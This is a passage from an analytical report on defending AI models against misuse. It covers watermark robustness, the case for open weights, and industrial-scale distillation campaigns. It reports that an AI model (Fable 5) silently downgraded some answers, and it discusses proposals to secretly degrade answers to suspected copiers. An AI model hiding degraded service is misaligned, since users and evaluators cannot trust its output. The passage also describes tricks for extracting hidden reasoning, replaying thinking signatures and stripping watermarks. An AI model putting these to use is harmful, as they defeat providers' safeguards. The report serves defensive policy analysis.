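where ξ is the noise, σ its typical size and g the gradient. The top of the fraction is large when the two point the same way, and the bottom removes the effect of their sizes. For text that has nothing to do with the key, ψ follows a standard bell curve, so a threshold of about 2.33 gives a false-positive rate of 1%.

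GaussMark needs a lot of noise for a strong signal, and the noise makes the writing worse. MarkTune starts with a little noise, then uses reinforcement learning to reward the model for a higher ψ and penalise it for drifting from good human writing or from a stronger model's output. Zhao and colleagues found that the model learned to carry a clear mark with little loss of quality. On 200-token news passages written by one small model, Qwen3-4B, the detector found 96% of MarkTune's marks and 79% of GaussMark's, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

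They also edited the passages and compared the results with those for SynthID-Text, which the serving software adds:

| Passages by Qwen3-4B | MarkTune detected | SynthID-Text detected |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 96% | 99% |
| 20% of words replaced with synonyms | 55% | 85% |
| Light paraphrase | 85% | 58% |
| Heavy paraphrase | 25% | 7% |
| Translated into French and back | 86% | 82% |

MarkTune held up worse when synonyms replaced single words and better when software rewrote whole sentences. The result for rewritten sentences matters more because a propagandist would be more likely to use a paraphrasing tool than to swap individual words. Results were similar on an older model, Llama2-7B.

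The mark also survived some changes to the weights. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the marked models on ordinary web text for 1,500 steps, and the detector still found a substantial share of the marks. Compressing the weights didn't remove the mark either. These tests used small models and short passages, and an attacker trying to remove the mark might do better than ordinary fine-tuning did.

The developer would have to keep the original, unmarked weights private, because anyone who had them could use them to avoid the watermark. One developer's watermark also doesn't cover other developers' models. If Kimi carried a watermark and GLM didn't, a propagandist who wanted to avoid detection would choose GLM. Data filtering has the same problem, since an attacker can look for the most capable model whose developer didn't filter its training data. These measures would be much more effective if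 every developer of leading open models adopted them.

### The case for open release

Much of the appeal of open weights comes from the same loss of developer control that makes them risky. According to AISI, users can run a model without sending data to the developer, adapt it to their own work, pay only for computing power, and rely on it without worrying that the provider will change or retire it. Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 overnight in June 2026 after a government order, which could not have happened to a model on their own computers.

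Open models also serve people whom companies would not bother to serve. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Its licence keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. Farmers in East Africa can photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on their phone without a signal. In Switzerland, a public consortium trained a national model and released its weights, data and code.

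Safety research benefits too. Verma and colleagues, for example, needed open-weight models for their experiments on watermarks and refusals.

In cybersecurity, the dispute is over whether open models help attackers or defenders more. An open model can help small software teams left off a closed provider's list of approved defenders, and Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders as well as attackers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated and thinks the industry should not release dangerous capabilities openly, because a ransomware gang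 can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early October 2026 that the danger had been exaggerated. By then, GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month. Its abilities were similar to those that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview in April, but Lambert saw little public evidence that much had changed. He thought that if the Mythos weights had leaked in April, attacks would have increased but the world would have been more or less fine.

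A rush of serious security flaws followed, in what some people called "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, mostly stood by the argument but admitted he was nervous about it, and was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive and turbulent period of repairs. He is right that an attack such as Epoch AI's on Firefox is only one step, since a criminal must still get people to visit the malicious page, but phishing gangs do that every day. The number of flaws disclosed doesn't settle the argument either, because it doesn't show who found them or whether they used an open model.

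A few months without apparent harm after one release are also weak evidence that the next model will be safe, since it may be better at attacks or at biology. Because a developer can delay a release but can't take the weights back afterwards, there is good reason to test a model with its safeguards removed before releasing it, and to hold back the few that would give serious help with a weapon. This is a poor reason to withhold low-risk models, such as one that diagnoses crop diseases on a farmer's phone.

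In the United States, developers still decide whether to release a model's weights. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. The Next Web reported in August that the White House's voluntary reviews of powerful models didn't cover open ones either.

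## How do the three defences fare when someone copies a model through its outputs?

Someone can copy a closed model's abilities by training another model on its answers (distillation, threat F above). Access controls can limit how many answers the copier collects, alignment training can keep the model from revealing the most useful material, and a watermark may leave a trace in the copy.

### How one model learns from another

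Researchers call the model that supplies the answers the teacher and the model in training the student. Wei and Shu (2026), in *A Public Theory of Distillation Resistance via Constraint-Coupled Reasoning Architectures*, write the goal as

E[d(S(x), T(x))] ≤ ε

Here x is a request, T(x) is the teacher's answer, S(x) is the student's answer, and d measures how much the two differ. E is the average over many requests. The copier adjusts the student's weights until the average difference falls below a small amount, ε. The copier needs only requests and answers, which every customer has.

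AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* uses the term "adversarial distillation" for systematic copying without permission.

A teacher model can also grade the student model's work. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria. A developer can use such grades in reinforcement learning in place of human ratings.

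Copiers especially want the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. A student model trained on that reasoning can imitate the steps to a hard problem's answer, which it would otherwise have to work out itself. Many US companies therefore hide the reasoning and show customers a summary. To test whether this helps, OpenAI trained one copy of a student on a strong teacher's exact reasoning and another on the summaries and final answers that customers see. The first generally did better on cybersecurity tests, according to 凤凰网's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026). Hiding the reasoning therefore makes copying less effective, although a copier can still train on the summaries and answers.

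### Who is accused of copying

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges (requests and their answers) with Claude. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a US House of Representatives committee the same month that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. In a June letter, Anthropic attributed another 28.8 million exchanges and about 25,000 accounts to Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. By September, Anthropic had found further campaigns by seven companies.

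| Company | Exchanges in the February account | Exchanges in the September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Z.ai | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count given |
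| SenseTime | Not named | No count given |

Anthropic linked the February campaigns to particular companies through internet addresses, account details and, in some cases, information from other AI companies. Some of the account details matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while MiniMax was still training its model. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

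On 8 September 2026, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It names five of the seven companies that Anthropic named, leaving out Xiaomi and SenseTime, and adds StepFun. The agencies believe that the Chinese government probably knew about the copying. They call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and describe DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million as misleading, because it omits the cost of the copied data.

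### How much did the copying contribute?

The number of exchanges doesn't measure how much a student model learned from them. Some of the traffic had other purposes, such as cleaning up the copier's existing training data or writing software for its laboratory. Anthropic says that in its own research, distillation significantly improved models with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. The copied data could therefore plausibly have contributed a lot, but only the accused companies could measure how much, by training the same model with and without it.

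The advisory's dates are also inconsistent. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but Anthropic didn't release Sonnet 4.5 until September 2025, and R1 came out early that year. DeepSeek could have used Sonnet 4.5 for later versions, but not for the original R1. The advisory includes gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot copied, although OpenAI published that model's weights.

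In a White House memo in April, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that those who copied American models could not reproduce their full abilities and instead sold similar models at a lower price, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

The American companies also have a stake in the argument because they compete with the companies they accuse. Anthropic uses distillation to defend export controls on chips, arguing that it explains rapid progress in China that would otherwise look like evidence that the controls had failed. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence when it blamed people associated with Moonshot for part of a campaign in July. In *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S.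 AI models*, Johnson (2026) adds that American AI companies face lawsuits from authors, artists and media organisations, who say the companies trained on their work illegally.

China has threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026).

Several companies probably copied models on a large scale, since Anthropic, OpenAI and the agencies all describe similar methods. The evidence that those companies' models depend on this copying is much weaker.

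### Why closing accounts doesn't stop the copying

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so copiers there usually go through resellers known as transfer stations. The resellers open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards, or use API keys stolen from real customers. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

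Alibaba had a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that used disposable email addresses and home internet connections. When Anthropic banned them, Alibaba quickly switched to a second pool. Some of its accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so closing one network can interrupt several companies' copying until they find another network.

Rate limits are also easy to get around with this many accounts. At its peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or up to about 850 per account. A programmer running several AI agents could plausibly send as many. Xiaomi's requests averaged only about 13 per account per day. In the campaign that OpenAI found in July, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 suspicious requests over two days (春夏冬, 2026, *米当局、中国AI6社が米国製AIを「産業規模で蒸留」と警告 OpenAIとアンソロピックも遮断を公表*). That is about four per user, too few for any reasonable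 rate limit to stop.

Providers have more success when they compare accounts. In February, Anthropic found DeepSeek accounts that shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times. The US agencies list other warning signs, including an account that connects from many internet addresses, one that runs day and night, and a new subscription that reaches its limit immediately. A provider that finds links between accounts can close the whole network at once. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI sometimes bans tens of thousands of accounts in a week. However, the provider risks closing the account of a customer whose key was stolen.

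Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) gives early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data that copiers collect by around 90 to 99%. The campaigns were so big that the remaining data could still matter. A 90% cut would have left Alibaba with about 15 million exchanges, nearly as many as Anthropic had found at all three companies combined in February. A 99% cut would have left 1.5 million, ten times the number Anthropic first attributed to DeepSeek. Anthropic also can't count copying it hasn't detected.

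Some copiers don't need accounts. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, who got them from apps and routing services that had logged their users' requests. MiniMax set up a reselling service through a shell company with no obvious connection to it. The service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and Anthropic believes MiniMax built it to collect customers' exchanges with them. In such cases the requests may come from ordinary customers asking ordinary questions, and so show no unusual pattern.

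The strictest form of access control has held up better. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which only selected organisations can use. But a company can't protect its main products this way if it wants to sell them to the public.

### Why refusals rarely help

In Anthropic's example, someone copying a model prompts it to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Thousands of honest analysts might ask for the same thing, and a model that refused would be useless to them. The request becomes suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts, a pattern the model can't detect because it sees one conversation at a time.

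Some of the copiers' requests came from real customers. Over ten days, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude, passed off Claude's answers as Kimi's and saved at least some of them for training. DeepSeek did something similar to people who used its models through programming tools. Xiaomi answered its customers with its own model but later replayed their sessions to Claude. Those sessions contained names, contact details and company data.

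One of Moonshot's customers was probably connected with the Chinese military. This customer uploaded footage of one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. Anthropic's access controls are supposed to keep such users out, but Moonshot gave this one access through fraudulent accounts. The customer probably did not know that Claude was doing the analysis.

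Refusals are more useful when a copier asks for hidden reasoning, because the wording of the request can reveal the copier's aim. Alibaba added an instruction to every request telling Claude to write out its reasoning between special tags. DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Another copier asked it to translate earlier reasoning into various languages. One company sent over 12,000 test requests, each with a different trick. Claude rejected the vast majority, but the company used the few tricks that worked in a larger campaign.

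A more elaborate trick exploited how Anthropic's system keeps track of Claude's hidden reasoning. Along with an answer, the API returns a "thinking signature", a reference that the system uses to retrieve the reasoning if the conversation continues. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved the signatures, opened new conversations and got Claude to turn them back into readable text. In the July campaign against OpenAI, the operators similarly pasted encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and asked the model to decode it. They didn't need to break the encryption, because the model could already read the text.

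Fixing this took changes outside the model as well as inside it. 春夏冬 reports that OpenAI stopped users from resending another user's encrypted reasoning and began withholding answers that might leak reasoning. Anthropic now prevents new API accounts from editing the messages that come before Claude's reasoning, a common way to make the model reveal it.

Models have also become better at protecting their reasoning. In internal tests, OpenAI had six AI attackers try to extract it. On average they succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026). This is one of the clearest successes for a model's own judgement against copying. But at a success rate of 0.2%, a trial of 12,000 requests would produce about 24 successes, and the copier could reuse whatever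 worked. The provider therefore has to spot the trial and close the accounts before the larger campaign begins. Copiers can also still collect a model's answers, even if it never reveals its reasoning.

### Why abilities copy more easily than safeguards

According to Wei and Shu, a student model may come close to its teacher in useful abilities after distillation but still fall far short of it in the properties that keep a model under control, such as consistent refusals.

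A student model trained on a teacher model's answers doesn't get the accounts, classifiers and logs around the teacher. It could learn to refuse from examples of the teacher refusing, but someone copying the teacher by asking about programming will get few such examples and can delete them.

A teacher model that refuses every dangerous question can still make a student model trained on its outputs more dangerous. Anthropic found that a distilled model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about either subject. The student may already have the facts from its own training data and learn from the teacher how to reason about them. If so, the teacher's refusals protect dangerous information much better than they protect its general skill.

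Safeguards make it harder to copy a particular dangerous skill directly. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai tried to collect hacking answers from Fable. The safeguards spoiled so much of the attempt that Z.ai gave up, and its employees turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. A strict provider can protect its own model, but the copier may get a similar skill from a less careful competitor or from the same provider's older products.

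The weak safeguards on GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, described earlier, fit Wei and Shu's account, but they don't show that distillation caused the weakness. Z.ai could have given its model too little safety training without copying anyone. A better test would measure how often a model refuses harmful requests before and after training on a well-protected teacher's answers.

### A proposal to tie the two together

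Wei and Shu regard the three defences as complementary. In their account, alignment improves a model's behaviour, access control makes copying more expensive, and watermarking helps to identify and deter copiers. But a copier may still get the model's abilities without its safeguards, so they also propose designing the model so that the two are hard to separate.

In their design, each step of the model's internal reasoning has a "burden", b, which measures how unstable the step is. The burdens add up with weights α as the reasoning goes on:

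L = α₁b₁ + α₂b₂ + … + αₜbₜ

As L grows, the model can move to fewer internal states at each step, which makes badly unstable reasoning increasingly difficult. Wei and Shu hope that strong performance would then depend on stable reasoning. If a student came within ε of the teacher's abilities, it would also have to come within g(ε) of the teacher's stability, where g(ε) shrinks to zero as ε does.

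The design is untested, and Wei and Shu do not explain how to measure the burden, treating the method as a trade secret. To test the design, they suggest building two teachers, one with it and one without, then distilling matching students from each and comparing the students.

Even a working version might not do what a safety team wants. The condition applies to a teacher and a student from the same model family, but a rival would train a student of its own design. Stability also does not ensure that a model refuses harmful requests, since a model could reason stably about how to make a poison.

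### The trace of a watermark in a copied model

If the teacher's answers carry a watermark, the student may learn it. A student trained on enough text with a green-list mark learns to favour the same green tokens after the same sequences of words. Its writing then contains slightly more green tokens than unwatermarked text would, even though nobody runs the watermarking software on it.

Tom Sander and co-authors showed in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) that a watermark can leave a detectable trace in models trained on watermarked text. They fine-tuned models on text that was partly watermarked. When they had access to a fine-tuned model's weights, they could detect the trace even if only 5% of the training text was watermarked. The p-value was below 10⁻⁵, meaning that a model that had never seen watermarked text would produce a result this strong less than once in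 100,000 tests.

The tester needs the watermark's secret key and access to the student model. With the student's weights, the tester can feed it marked text and check which token it predicts at each point. Text the student probably trained on, such as the provider's saved answers to suspicious accounts, is more useful because the student's bias is strongest after sequences from its training data. Without the weights, the tester has to collect a lot of the student's output and look for a weaker signal. In both cases, the tester must ignore green sequences that the student could have copied from its context.

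Companies that publish their weights, such as Moonshot and Z.ai, therefore make the test easier. But the trace is weaker if the copier mixes the marked answers with a lot of other text. It is also weaker if the watermark's lists depend on longer sequences of words, since each sequence then appears less often in the student's training data.

A copier who knows about the watermark can remove it. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025) found two methods that eliminated the inherited watermark. In the first, the copier works out which word choices the watermark favours and paraphrases the training text to remove them. In the second, the copier trains the student on the marked text unchanged, then cancels the learned bias by adjusting the student's word choices as it generates text. The second method preserved more of what the student had learned. However,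 the adjustment happens in the software that runs the student, so if the copier published the weights, a tester could run them without the adjustment and might still find the watermark.

A trace wouldn't show how the copier got the text. Claude's marked answers now appear all over the web, and a company might collect them in an ordinary web crawl or buy them from a vendor, as SenseTime did. A provider could get better evidence by using a separate key for accounts it already suspects. If the student carried that key's mark, its training data must have included answers given to those accounts.

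None of this helps with most of the campaigns already described, because Anthropic started watermarking text in August 2026 and the exchanges in its September table come from March to July. By the time a provider finds a trace, the student model already exists. The provider can use the result in a lawsuit or to support sanctions, but it can't remove the copied abilities from the student.

### Should providers secretly give copiers worse answers?

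The US agencies recommend that providers "subtly alter responses" when they suspect malicious distillation, so that copiers gain less. According to 春夏冬, their suggestions include making the reasoning shallower and varying the changes so that the copier doesn't notice. They advise providers not to tell a customer that a weaker model is answering, but to inform safety researchers and outside evaluators.

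Secrecy is useful because a copier who is openly blocked switches to another account, often automatically, while one who doesn't notice the change keeps paying for poor training data. Anthropic seems to have considered a related idea. Trend Micro found that leaked Claude Code source code contained a feature that inserts fake tool descriptions into its traffic to stop competitors from training on it.

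The main drawback of giving suspected copiers worse answers is that some honest customers will get them too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 of a provider's million customers are copiers, and that its detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. The provider would give worse answers to 900 copiers and 999 honest customers. Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, reports that the agencies have high-confidence cases in mind. If the detector wrongly flagged only 0.01% of honest customers, about 100 would get worse answers. But a customer whose account is blocked can complain and get it back, while one who gets subtly worse answers may never find out, and might ship faulty software or act on bad medical information.

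Acting on a correct suspicion can still harm people who aren't copying the model. Resellers mix copiers' requests with those of other customers, and Moonshot forwarded requests from people who thought they were using Kimi. If Anthropic had quietly degraded its answers to Moonshot's accounts, many of the worse answers would have gone to those people. The copiers would have been better able to notice because, according to the agencies, they already run elaborate quality checks to detect such countermeasures. Ordinary customers don't run such checks.

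Secretly altering answers also conflicts with the effort to train honest models. Deliberately shallow reasoning gives customers something other than what they paid for, even though it isn't a false statement, and deliberate errors would be worse. Customers who know that a provider alters answers have reason to wonder whether any disappointing answer was deliberate.

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, its safety document disclosed that the model would silently downgrade some requests related to advanced AI development. WinBuzzer (2026) describes this hidden safeguard as also covering suspected distillation, in which someone copies a model by training another on its outputs. Researchers objected, and Anthropic apologised. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Flagged requests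 now go visibly to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, or return a reason for the refusal if they come through the API. WinBuzzer adds that copiers may find visible safeguards easier to probe, and that the change could bring more false alarms while the classifiers improve.

Hidden changes also distort research, because anyone measuring Fable's abilities or refusals needs to know which model answered. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that even the visible switch caused trouble, because Claude Code recorded it in a separate log and evaluators had to search for the answers that came from Opus. The agencies' exception for researchers would help those the provider knows about. But an independent researcher who sends thousands of similar requests from an ordinary account to test a model might look much like a copier, and would not be told about the change.

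Summarised reasoning has fewer of these drawbacks. It makes copying less rewarding, and because providers openly apply it to everyone, they don't have to guess who is copying. However, honest customers can't check the model's full reasoning.
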